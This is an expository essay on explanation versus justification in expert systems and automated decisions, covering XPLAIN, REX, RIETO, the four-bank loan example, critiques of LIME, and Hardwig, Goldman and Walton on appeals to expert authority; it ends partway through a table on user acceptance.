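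Developers used the framework for several other programs, including one that diagnosed faults in a space station and one that helped physicians prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care, but it did not catch on outside this research. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers of expert systems were slow and reluctant to adopt such frameworks. They suggest that developers saw the abstract principles as a burden because the extra work did not improve the program's reasoning. For example, a developer who already knows that high calcium calls for a lower dose can quickly write that rule without spelling out the principles behind it.

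### REX and the separate line of explanation

An alternative is to leave the expert system alone and find reasons for its advice afterwards. Swartout considered a version of this in 1983, in which a program would analyze finished code and work back to the principles behind it. He doubted that this would save much effort, because the analyzer would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN's program writer. It would also face ambiguity, since more than one rationale might fit the same code.

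Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, treated explanation as a complex problem separate from the one the expert system solves. A longer paper, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), argued that most existing explanation facilities printed little more than the detailed steps of problem solving, which suited the engineers who maintained the system much better than it suited its users. A good explanation for users often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result.

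Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, makes the same complaint about XPLAIN. He calls its output excellent but thinks the information is best suited to engineers. That judgment is open to question, because XPLAIN filtered out the programming details and printed statements about the heart.

Wick bases his argument mainly on human experts, who forget many of the details of how they solved a problem. When someone asks for an explanation, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook knowledge. He suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of what makes human explanations good. A program with the same freedom would produce a *line of reasoning* that leads to the advice and, through a second process, a separate *line of explanation* for the user.

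Lacave and Díez describe Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, as working in stages. The expert system solves the problem and produces clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass on. An explanation module, which has its own knowledge of the subject, searches for concepts that connect and justify them, and another module puts the result into English. The account is based on clues from what the expert system did, but the connections between them need only be plausible. Wick and Thompson call the result an explanation, though much of it is justification in the sense used here.

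A German tool called RIETO took the idea further and ignored the trace altogether. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built it to defend plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe, a machine that rotates the part while a tool cuts it. In their sample session, a user asks why a certain cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO goes through these steps:

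1. It collects the rules in its knowledge base that have a conclusion about insert size.
2. It keeps those that apply to the part in question.
3. It keeps those whose conclusions agree with the plan.
4. It prints the most specific one that remains. Here it is a recommendation to use a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section.

The user can also ask for the source of the recommendation, and RIETO prints the title of a textbook on lathing. It can justify a plan in the same way whether a program, an expert or the user made it, so its answer is not evidence of how the insert was chosen.

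Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the third step creates a bias in favor of the plan. Other features partly offset this bias. If no applicable rule supports the plan, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the choice and lists the rules that favor other choices. A user can also propose a different value and see the arguments for and against each. If all the arguments favor the user's value, RIETO prints that it is the better one. XPLAIN was not built to argue against its own program. RIETO's check is only partly independent because it shares a knowledge base with the planning program. If both programs use the same wrong rule, RIETO will cite it in support of the plan.

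### Whether a reconstructed account deceives

Kühn and Birk ask whether such a tool deceives its users. They agree that it deceives developers, who need to check that the system applies its knowledge correctly and can do so only with a trace. They argue that end users mainly need to know how good the proposed solution is, and that arguments for and against it are more useful for this than a list of the program's steps. On this view, the tool misleads a user when the solution with the most convincing arguments is far from the one that works best in practice.

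This is a reasonable reply for a user who has one plan to accept or reject, but it is weaker for someone who will use the system again. A dosing program might, for example, lower digitalis for every patient over 80 and have no rule about calcium. It lowers the dose for an 85-year-old with high calcium because of the patient's age. A separate module then looks for a supporting argument, finds the high calcium, and prints the causal explanation about automaticity. The dose is sensible and the pharmacology is correct. A week later, a 60-year-old with high calcium gets the full dose, and the physician doesn't check it because the earlier explanation suggested that the program takes calcium into account.

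REX is less exposed to this than RIETO as long as its filter lets the important clues through. But Wick proposes that when a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could present "a second more understandable approach" instead. The user would then learn a method that the system does not follow. The comparison with human experts is a weak defense, because people reconstruct what they have forgotten, while a program can keep a complete trace. Reconstructed reasons are also not always the real ones, as the physicians behind MYCIN's rules showed.

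REX's separate store of knowledge conflicts with Moore and Paris's requirement that the text come from the knowledge used for problem solving. Barzilay and colleagues make the more practical objection that the explanation module must repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done.

The Security Assistant, a program that recommends ways to protect a computer system, uses a compromise. As it reasons, it fills in a second, simpler model of the situation and generates its explanations from that model. The explanations therefore stay connected to the program's actual reasoning without repeating it. The second model still leaves things out, such as the relation the Assistant uses to link an asset and a location with a likely method of attack.

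Teachers often begin with a simplified account that is wrong but easy to grasp, and Swartout proposed that XPLAIN might do the same with what he called "white lies". For potassium, it could first describe the old fixed reduction and then the sliding one that replaced it. XPLAIN would store the differences between the two versions, so it could correct the first account once the user had understood it.

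A program that reconstructs an argument for its advice could include a similar safeguard by stating that it may have reached the advice differently. This would mostly answer the charge of deception, but the user would still not know what the program will advise for the next patient.

Statements about the same dose can come from any of the three sources below, and the wording alone may not show which.

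| Source | An account of the lower dose | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time trace | Calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose by 0.8 | The steps the program took for this patient, including its thresholds and constants | Record-keeping can hide the medically important step, and an accurate report of a bad rule can pass for a defense of it |
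| Design rationale | High calcium and digitalis can both lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program writer included a reduction | Why the rule exists and what kinds of cases it is meant to cover | The reason may be false or out of date, and users may assume that the program considers it afresh for each patient |
| After-the-fact argument | A separate module finds that pharmacology supports a lower dose for a patient with high calcium | Whether the advice is defensible, given what the module's builders knew about the subject | The program may have reached the advice on other grounds, and may treat a similar patient differently |

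## Whether justification differs from explanation

When XPLAIN prints that high calcium and digitalis can both lead to ventricular fibrillation, the user learns both why the lower dose is justified and how the rule got into the program. Writers on expert systems have called sentences like this explanations, justifications, or both. Philosophers and lawyers now disagree about which of the two a bank, hospital or court owes to the people its software affects.

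### How writers use the two words

Swartout treated justification as one kind of explanation. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, report his complaint that systems like MYCIN could explain what they did but could not justify it. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, does the same, counting traces, accounts of strategy and "deep" explanations as three kinds of explanation, of which only the deep kind justifies a result. For example, if a program blames a dead car engine on a clogged fuel filter, the deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Clancey went further and used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms that differ in emphasis.

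*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) distinguishes justification from explanation. Following a survey by Biran and Cotton, Miller says a justification shows why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was reached. This report uses the term in a similar sense.

Mueller and colleagues write that the early systems showed justifications but not explanations. This looks like the reverse of Swartout's complaint, but the disagreement is mostly verbal, and MYCIN fits both descriptions. Swartout asked whether a program could give the medical reasons for a rule, and printing the rule did not do that. Mueller and colleagues ask whether the printout helped a particular person understand the system. A printed rule shows what a conclusion rests on, which is enough for a justification in their sense, but a physician can read it and still not know how the program works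 or where it goes wrong. Mueller and colleagues hold that persuasion should come only from understanding how a system works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

Kass and Finin distinguish explanation from justification by what the speaker intends. They adapt an analysis by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which people explain something when they give an answer they believe correct, intending the listener to know why the thing is so. People justify a conclusion when they offer something they believe supports it, intending the listener to accept it as support, which is a weaker aim. This distinction works reasonably well for conversations between people, but a program has no intentions, so the test would have to apply to its developers. It would also count some sincere mistakes as explanations, such as when a developer cites a patient's potassium level to explain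 a dose, wrongly believing that the program used it.

In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation reports what actually happened in the decision process, while a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects. They contrast this with the view of Hénin and Le Métayer, who require a justification to appeal to an outside standard such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues think a justification can succeed without one, provided the recipient can find its reasons reasonable.

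These usages mix up whether an account matches the process, whether its reasons are good, and how it affects the reader. Medical teachers' false but memorable story about bacteria eating glucose shows the danger of judging a justification by its effect on the reader. In what follows, a reason is good if it is true and properly supports the decision, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

### Motivating and normative reasons

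Part of the confusion comes from the word "why". Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between asking "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round without any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers had a reason to make them so. A physician who asks why the Digitalis Advisor lowered a dose might want to know how come (calcium was above the threshold) or what for (to avoid a dangerous heart rhythm). The physician might also ask a separate question, whether lowering the dose was right.

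Philosophers of action distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favor of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains his donation. But John also knows that his doctor could test him just as well without putting other patients at risk, so the normative reasons favor going to the doctor.

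The same consideration can both explain an action and justify it. If John had gone to the doctor to avoid endangering other people, the reason that moved him would also have been a good one. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Babic and colleagues quote, uses "motivating" and "normative" to mark what we are asking about a reason, not to separate two kinds of reason. This resolves the puzzle about XPLAIN. The fact about calcium favors a lower dose, and the program writer used it to create the rule, so it can appear in both a justification and an explanation.

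Programs have no motives, but Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, suggest that an algorithm's nearest equivalent is whatever causally connects the features of a case to the output. In an expert system, this could be the conditions that made a rule fire, which a trace records, or the considerations that led the builders to write the rule, which a design rationale records.

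A motivating reason also differs from a description of the mechanism behind an action. Babic and colleagues imagine a parent who asks a child to explain throwing a rock at a window. A child who starts with "I moved my left arm" has misunderstood the question. They conclude that the parent wants a justification, but this seems only half right, because the parent wants to know what the child was thinking. If the child threw the rock out of boredom and only later remembered that there was a fire in the house, mentioning the fire would evade the question, even though it was an excellent reason to break the window.

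The example works better as a warning about very large models, where a complete record of the computation would be as unhelpful as a description of how the child's arm moved. It applies less well to MYCIN's traces, which at least included medical conditions that a physician could recognize.

### Four banks refuse the same loan

Tajouri and colleagues follow an imaginary loan applicant who earns 900 a month, has a stable job and has two recent defaults. The lender's risk score for this person starts at 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8.

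Suppose the same person applies to four banks, and each refuses anyone with a score above 0.55. Ash Bank and Elm Bank calculate the score as above. Birch Bank and Cedar Bank ignore the defaults and add the 0.3 for the applicant's postcode, which they use to avoid customers from an ethnic minority. All four programs give a score of 0.8. Each bank refuses the loan and sends a letter citing one reason.

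| Bank | What added 0.3 to the score | Reason in the letter | Faithful account? | Good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Two recent defaults | Two recent defaults | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | Postcode | Postcode | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Postcode | Two recent defaults | No | Yes |
| Elm | Two recent defaults | Postcode | No | No |

Elm's letter is odd but not impossible. An employee who couldn't see inside the program might have looked through the week's refusals and noticed that they all came from one part of town.

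An account can be faithful or unfaithful, and its reasons can be good or bad, in any combination. Ash and Cedar send exactly the same letter, so the applicant can't tell them apart by reading it carefully.

The difference shows up when the applicant acts on the letters. Once the defaults drop off the record, the score at Ash and Elm falls to 0.5 and both banks lend. Birch and Cedar still calculate 0.8 and refuse. If the applicant instead moves to another part of town, only Birch and Cedar lend. Ash and Birch, the banks with faithful letters, each named a change that would reverse its decision. Cedar's letter leads the applicant to wait years for nothing, and Elm's might lead to a pointless move.

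Birch gives a disgraceful reason, but its letter is useful to the applicant and to any regulator because it is evidence of discrimination. Cedar discriminates in the same way but hides it. Someone who asked only for good reasons would prefer Cedar's letter to Birch's.

The two properties are more closely connected across many decisions than in a single letter. If Cedar lends to people who have two defaults but live elsewhere, it doesn't follow the rule cited in its letter. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who cites lack of remorse to explain harsh sentences for Black defendants but never applies that reason to white defendants. Lack of remorse might be an acceptable reason in each case, but the pattern is unjust. Whether a reason is good depends partly on whether the decision-maker applies it to everyone, which is a fact about how the decisions are made.

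### What an after-the-fact account leaves out

Babic has argued that many methods presented as explaining AI do little more than Elm's employee does. In a 2022 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, he imagined a court clerk telling a prisoner that the judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

In Babic and Cohen's more detailed printed version, the clerk does not know how the judge decided and searches that morning's decisions for a pattern. Everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and this prisoner had not, so the clerk offers that as the reason. The clerk might just as well have found that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. The evidence would be the same for either reason, but people find the diploma sensible and reject the T-shirt as absurd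 because they already know something about how judges decide and what the law lets them consider.

Babic and Cohen mainly criticize LIME, a widely used method for explaining the output of models too complex to read. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one case and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. Babic and Cohen give the example of an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their admission-test scores and college grades. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, which LIME approximates with a straight line. The two almost coincide near an average applicant, with a test score of 165 and a grade average of 3.6. At a test score of 175, however, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4, so the explanation would mislead a student who relied on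 it.

LIME's defenders can reply that it draws a new line for each applicant, so nobody should use one person's line to advise another. Babic and Cohen think this makes the problem worse, because two rejected students may each receive a line that would have admitted the other. If the students compared their lines, they would realize that neither had learned the school's actual rule.

The comparison with the clerk is too harsh on LIME in one respect. The clerk can only look at past decisions, but LIME, as Tajouri and colleagues describe it, makes small changes to the applicant's details and reruns the model on each version. A clerk who could do the same might ask the judge to reconsider the prisoner in a different shirt, and would discover that the shirt made no difference. Such tests provide causal evidence about the model. The objection about straight lines and curves still applies, because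 a test near one case gives little evidence about cases further away.

Babic and Cohen suggest that it would be more honest for the clerk to say that nobody knows why the judge decided this way, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds and a diploma might have helped. The clerk would then be openly offering a justification without claiming to explain the decision. The remaining disagreement is over whether people should settle for that.

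### The case for asking only for justification

Babic and Cohen report an argument by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield that we should distinguish justification from explanation. In her example, a bank's opaque program turns down an applicant, and the bank may not know which features of the application were responsible. Hadfield thinks the bank can still give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score or too little work experience, but it must not cite race. On this view, the bank owes the applicant a reason that follows the community's rules, whether or not that reason produced the result.

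Babic, Cohen and Savulescu similarly argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification but not to an explanation, and that a reliable and justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. In their central example, a program ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. Even with a perfect account of the program's arithmetic, he would not know whether his place is fair. Settling that requires arguments about need, the chance of a successful transplant, life expectancy, and whether race may play any part.

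This is a strong argument for demanding justification, but it doesn't show that explanation is unnecessary. The essay considers whether Tom's place might be acceptable if the hospital had assigned all 100 places by lot. Only some people would accept a fair lottery, but nobody could defend the queue this way unless there had really been one. Some of the best reasons in favor of a decision are facts about how it was made, and someone has to establish those facts.

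Babic and colleagues also argue that trust doesn't require understanding. People take paracetamol without knowing how it relieves pain, which even scientists don't fully understand. They trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. If a transparent program allocated organs by sensible criteria but also lowered a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who learned this would trust it less.

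The paracetamol example shows that a user can reasonably rely on something without knowing its mechanism, but it supports testing rather than justification. A drug trial measures results across many patients and doesn't supply a moral or medical argument for each tablet. The sports car example supports the essay's conclusion even less. People were right to lose trust in the program, and they could do so only because they had seen how it worked. A justification of one patient's place in the queue would probably mention need and survival and leave out the car.

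A third argument comes from the courts. In many kinds of appeal, American judges review the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what moved that judge. They may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favors the police, but they still ask whether the stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues take this as a model for judging software, though they mention that evidence of a bribe would matter.

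Babic and Cohen had already answered this argument in 2023. They wrote that courts accept stated reasons because judges often can't identify their real ones, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If judges could report what moved them, appeals would work much better. Programs do not share this limitation, so Babic and Cohen thought it fair to demand the real reasons from them. In their 2026 essay with Savulescu, they reply in effect that the real reasons can't be obtained from very large models either. All three still favor simple, readable models where these are practical.

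That may be a good reason to settle for less from a large neural network, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing by doing so. It also hardly applies to expert systems, which can report the rules they used.

A better argument for justification is that programs use stand-ins for the things that matter. MYCIN's San Joaquin Valley rule, for instance, used a patient's home as a stand-in for exposure to *Coccidioides*. A trace reporting only where the patient lived would be faithful but would puzzle many physicians, while a justification mentioning only exposure could mislead them by suggesting that the program had checked for it. A physician needs both the trace and the justification to judge the diagnosis.

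### Acceptable to whom

Tajouri and colleagues want justification for a different reason: people often find accurate explanations unsatisfying. If a bank tells applicants that their income is below the level needed to cover the monthly payments safely, they may reasonably ask who set that level and why. In the paper's sample justification, the threshold follows the bank's credit policy, rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and protects borrowers from debts they can't afford.

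This answers a fair question, but it justifies the policy, not the particular refusal. The bank could send the same paragraph to everyone it turned down, including someone whose income it had recorded wrongly. To catch that error, the applicant needs to see the figures the bank used.

A study of French university admissions shows how hard it can be to find reasons that people will accept. The national platform, Parcoursup, matches students to courses with a well-known algorithm, and universities apply their own criteria locally. About 23,000 rejected candidates a year appeal to the regional education authorities. The ministry can truthfully say that the matching method is technically sound and that the system complies with the law. Rejected students with excellent grades tend not to dispute this, but they believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and describing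 the algorithm doesn't address that belief. Some courses have more good applicants than places, so a rejected student may not accept even a well-justified refusal. If justification required acceptance, such a refusal would be unjustified even if it were fair.

The opposite failure is more worrying, because people can accept a reason they ought to reject. Tajouri and colleagues warn that a justification may be *strategic*, chosen because the recipient will accept it and not because it is the true reason. They describe a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighborhood. The company says it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, but its real purpose may be to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. If so, a trace would not expose the deception, because it would correctly report that the software tested the address, while the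 company misstated its reason for writing the rule. Checking a justification may therefore require evidence about the designers as well as a record of what the program did.

Miller notes that developers who want to win a user's trust may prefer a convincing account to one that is more likely to be true, particularly if they think it will lead the user to do something beneficial. But the user wants to understand the decision, and a justification can win their trust without helping them do so.

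### Why a good argument for one decision is not enough

Babic and Cohen's best argument against relying on justification alone involves two navy pilots, one flying behind the other. The pilot behind has to anticipate when the leader will slow down. On one flight the leader slows because of thick cloud, but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down. The next time they meet thick cloud, the leader slows, the follower does not expect it, and they may collide.

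The follower could use either reason to judge whether slowing down was sensible, but needs the real one to predict the leader's behavior. Similarly, a loan applicant deciding what to change before applying again needs the real reason for the decision.

The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, whose work Babic and Cohen discuss, offers a possible defense of people who give reasons other than their own. She distinguishes sincerity that requires speakers to state their actual reasons from sincerity that requires only that the stated reasons be legitimate grounds for the decision, and she argues that the law seldom needs the first kind. Babic and Cohen reply with a story about dating. Someone turns a man down, saying they never date anyone under six feet, and a month later he learns that they are seeing someone who is five foot eight. When he complains, they answer that height is a permissible reason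 for rejecting a person, even though it wasn't their reason. Few people would call that sincere. But the story shows only that the ordinary meaning of sincerity includes the speaker's real reasons. Mathilde Cohen's claim concerned what the law should require, and she did not apply it to algorithms. The pilots are better evidence because the answer they get affects more than their feelings.

Supporters of justification might reply that a person usually reviews the program's output before a decision is made. A loan officer who reads Cedar's letter can check the reason and overrule the program if it is false or weak. Bad decisions should often come with bad arguments, and a competent officer would notice some of them. This is a real advantage of asking for reasons, but it fails with Cedar because the applicant does have two defaults and they are a ground for caution. The officer would find the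 fault only by comparing the letters sent to many applicants and seeing that people in other postcodes got loans despite their defaults. Regular audits could do this without inspecting how the program works. They are a good safeguard, but they depend on examining the pattern of decisions, which no single applicant could do.

Babic and colleagues could also reply that they require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable. A good record makes it reasonable to follow a program in a typical case, but an overall success rate doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose a program recommends doses for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have failing kidneys, and makes 20 mistakes, all among those 50. It is right for 98% of patients overall but for only 60% of those with failing kidneys. A physician who knew the overall figure and read a plausible argument for each dose would have no warning of this,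 while one who knew that the program ignored kidney function would know which patients to check. Test results would also reveal the problem if someone had thought to report kidney patients separately.

The justification could instead cover the whole decision process. Babic and colleagues allow for this when they ask what a justification is supposed to justify. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first, discovers that this has led to a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. The final group of patients might look fairly balanced, but the hospital would still owe people an account of the change and the reason for it. This kind of justification is much harder to fake. It also can't replace explanation, because the hospital can't defend its rule for choosing patients without saying what the rule was and when it changed.

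Faithful explanations also have limits. A trace for a patient with high calcium doesn't show what the program would do about failing kidneys, so a user may need many traces, or a description of the whole rule set, to find where the program goes wrong. But even one faithful explanation gives the user something to test on the next case, which a justification that played no part in the decision doesn't.

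Babic and colleagues list several purposes a justification can serve apart from prediction. Having to give one checks power by committing the decision-maker to a statement that others can attack. It can also make people stop and think before acting, and it shows respect for those who lose out. They mention but reject another purpose, placating people and suppressing criticism. They doubt that software should write justifications at all, because they regard moral reasoning as a human task. This doubt is strongest where values conflict, as in the kidney queue. It matters less for XPLAIN, whose developers had already supplied the principle that a patient at greater risk should get less of the drug.

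Southwick proposed testing both explanations and justifications by whether they enable the user to act on a conclusion or refute it. He warned that some accounts leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. Suppose the loan applicant discovers that both defaults were clerical errors and sends proof to Ash and Cedar. Both correct the record. Ash's score falls to 0.5 and the loan goes through, but Cedar's score stays at 0.8.

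## When an appeal to authority is a genuine justification

People who take paracetamol because doctors and regulators approve of it are relying on authority, and it would be odd to call them irrational. A physician who follows a dosing program because eminent specialists helped build it may be equally reasonable.

A justification is *genuine* if its stated grounds are true, support the recommendation, and influenced the decision or the design behind it. XPLAIN's sentences about calcium meet this standard if the pharmacology is right. A sentence about the builders' standing can also meet it without mentioning pharmacology.

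### The case for deferring to experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but not all. He argues that a person has good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, even if they could never gather, assess or understand that person's evidence. If this were false, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, which Hardwig finds paradoxical.

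Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose article had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether the objections are any good. Even someone who picks a lesser expert by mistake gets a better opinion than their own. Hardwig makes an exception when there is reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

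Hardwig's argument is difficult to apply to an expert system because he insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. MYCIN's display named Victor Yu as the author of a rule, but many of the project's physicians could not say why their rules were correct. They may have learned the rules from someone who did know, but a user had no way to tell.

The other difficulty is that Hardwig's expert has investigated the specific claim the layperson accepts, while the physicians who advise on a dosing program never consider whether a particular patient should get a dose of 0.20. They supply rules and the program combines them, so a user also needs some reason to trust how it combines them.

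Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that an expert's explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, able and motivated. In their model, an explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar to the listener, then builds a path from it to the new idea. If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of tries is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 100 concepts, the average is 50 tries if they share one and 10 if they share nine. Each try takes time, and each failure makes it seem less likely that the two share much, so it can be rational to give up before finding a connection that exists.

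The formula assumes that the search is random, which is too pessimistic for a teacher who knows the student but may be fair for a program that knows nothing about its user. When explanation fails, the listener can still trust the explainer. Truong and colleagues consider this an inferior substitute, because people who accept knowledge on trust cannot apply it independently, adapt it or pass it on effectively.

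### "Because I said so"

An appeal to authority can be a reason without explaining anything. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of a child who asks why a second piece of candy is forbidden and hears "Because I said so". They call this a reason that gives no insight into how the decision came about. They think the same is true when a bank tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm's output was "no".

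On one view, a reason counts as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the listener act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Because these conditions test how useful a reason is to the listener, a reason could meet them without closely matching the process it explains. If a physician asks why a dosing program's recommended dose is low, praise for the program's builders is not a practical explanation, because it doesn't help the physician act in a more informed way.

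The comparison with parents is imperfect because a parent can make candy forbidden just by forbidding it, while a cardiologist's recommendation is only evidence that a dose is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the cardiologist is right.

### Evidence about the experts

Hardwig has been accused of making laypeople's trust look blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that novices who lack an expert's reasons can still have their own reasons to trust that expert over a rival. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the rivals' competence (including credentials), signs of bias, and past success.

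Novices can seldom check an expert's premises. But if one of two experts answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, which may come from coaching. A program's fluent English is even weaker evidence, since its developers may have written the sentences in advance.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Di Nucci (2025) points out in *Trusting Experts?* that formal qualifications are evidence of expertise, not expertise itself. Calling physicians "the best in the country" may only report their reputation.

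Bias is often easier for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A company's praise for the experts behind its own product deserves similar caution.

The agreement of other experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they have copied one another. Goldman shows this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. As an invented example, suppose an expert endorses 80% of treatments that work and 20% of those that don't. Their endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favor of the treatment.

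Now a colleague also endorses the treatment. If the colleague agrees with the expert 70% of the time whether or not the treatment works, the ratio for both endorsements together is 4 × (0.7/0.7) = 4, so the second endorsement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a colleague a "non-discriminating reflector". If the colleague examines the expert's reasons, and agrees 90% of the time when the treatment works but 30% when it doesn't, the combined ratio is 4 × (0.9/0.3) = 12. Similarly, ten dosing programs provide little more evidence than one if their builders all took the rules from the same textbook.

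Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence of all. Non-experts can sometimes judge that record because some questions become easy to answer with time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Likewise, people who can't repair a car can see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor chooses a medicine.

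*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that using such evidence well takes expertise, so the evidence won't reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgment. This is a serious objection to judging experts by their debates or credentials. It is weaker against a published count of a program's successes and failures, although someone still has to decide what counts as a success.

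### Questioning the claim about the physicians

Douglas Walton, who studies argumentation, is more skeptical than Hardwig. In *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014), he sets out the usual form of an argument from expert opinion: an expert in a subject asserts something within that subject, so it is true. For Walton, the conclusion holds only until someone asks a critical question that the arguer cannot answer adequately. His six basic questions apply to the claim that the best physicians in the country helped build a dosing program.

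| Walton's question | Applied to the dosing program |
|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | Who were the physicians, and who judged them to be the best? |
| Is this the expert's field? | Did they specialize in this drug and this kind of patient? |
| What did the expert assert that implies the conclusion? | Did any of them endorse this dose, or a rule that leads to it? |
| Is the expert personally reliable? | Were they honest and careful, and did they profit from sales? |
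| Do other experts agree? | Would other specialists have given the same rule? |
| Does evidence support the assertion? | Does the rule rest on clinical trials or on habit? |

The claim alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions. It doesn't even include the physicians' names, and Walton considers unnamed experts one of the most common problems with such arguments. The question of what the expert asserted may be the hardest to answer, because "input" could mean anything from writing the rules to attending one meeting.

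Walton notes that some critical questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others need supporting evidence. It seems fair to expect the program's seller to name the physicians on request, but a user who suspects them of taking bribes should have some evidence.

He also warns of a halo effect that makes people give experts' opinions too much credit and makes anyone who questions them look presumptuous. A junior doctor might well feel this effect on seeing the best physicians in the country mentioned on the screen.

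Walton and Hardwig disagree less than it first appears. Hardwig thinks laypeople should not try to settle the medical question themselves, and most of Walton's questions concern the experts and what they said. A hospital administrator with no medical training could find out who the physicians were and whether the company paid them.

### Three ways the claim can fail

Suppose three hospitals have dosing programs that display the same sentence beside every recommendation: "Built with the country's best cardiologists."

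At Northside Hospital, the sentence is false. The company consulted one retired family doctor.

Eminent cardiologists did write the rules at Lakeside, but they considered only adults. Today's patient is six months old, so the cardiologists' authority does not justify applying the rules in this case.

At Hillside, eminent cardiologists wrote a rule for exactly this kind of patient. Last year an engineer replaced it with a simpler formula that reduces the number of doses nurses have to give, and nobody removed the sentence crediting the cardiologists. That sentence is still true, and the cardiologists' knowledge is relevant to the patient, but the advice now comes from the engineer's formula.

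All three doses might still be correct. Walton uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between losing your reason for a belief and having a reason to think it is false. If an object looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, you have lost your reason for thinking it is red, but you have not shown that it is some other color. Similarly, once a physician at Lakeside learns that the cardiologists considered only adults, the claim no longer supports the infant's dose, but the dose could still be right.

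Each failure takes different evidence to uncover. A few phone calls might expose Northside's claim, while Lakeside's physicians need to know which patients the rules cover. At Hillside, someone would have to compare the program's trace with the cardiologists' original rule, because the sentence, like Cedar Bank's letter, gives a respectable reason that played no part in the decision.

The sentence is a genuine justification if the cardiologists are as good as the company claims, they wrote the rule for patients like this one, and the program applied it. Mueller and colleagues were right to warn that such statements may not be genuine, but even a genuine one can leave a user unable to tell good advice from bad, because the program prints the same sentence when one of the cardiologists' rules is mistaken.

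### What a blanket claim does to acceptance

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Users can't tell which are which, and accept 60% of each kind. Adding the sentence about the cardiologists raises acceptance to 90% of each kind. If the program instead gives a reason specific to each case, users accept 90% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice, because some of the reasons given for wrong advice look weak.

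| What users see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 48 | 12 | 20% |
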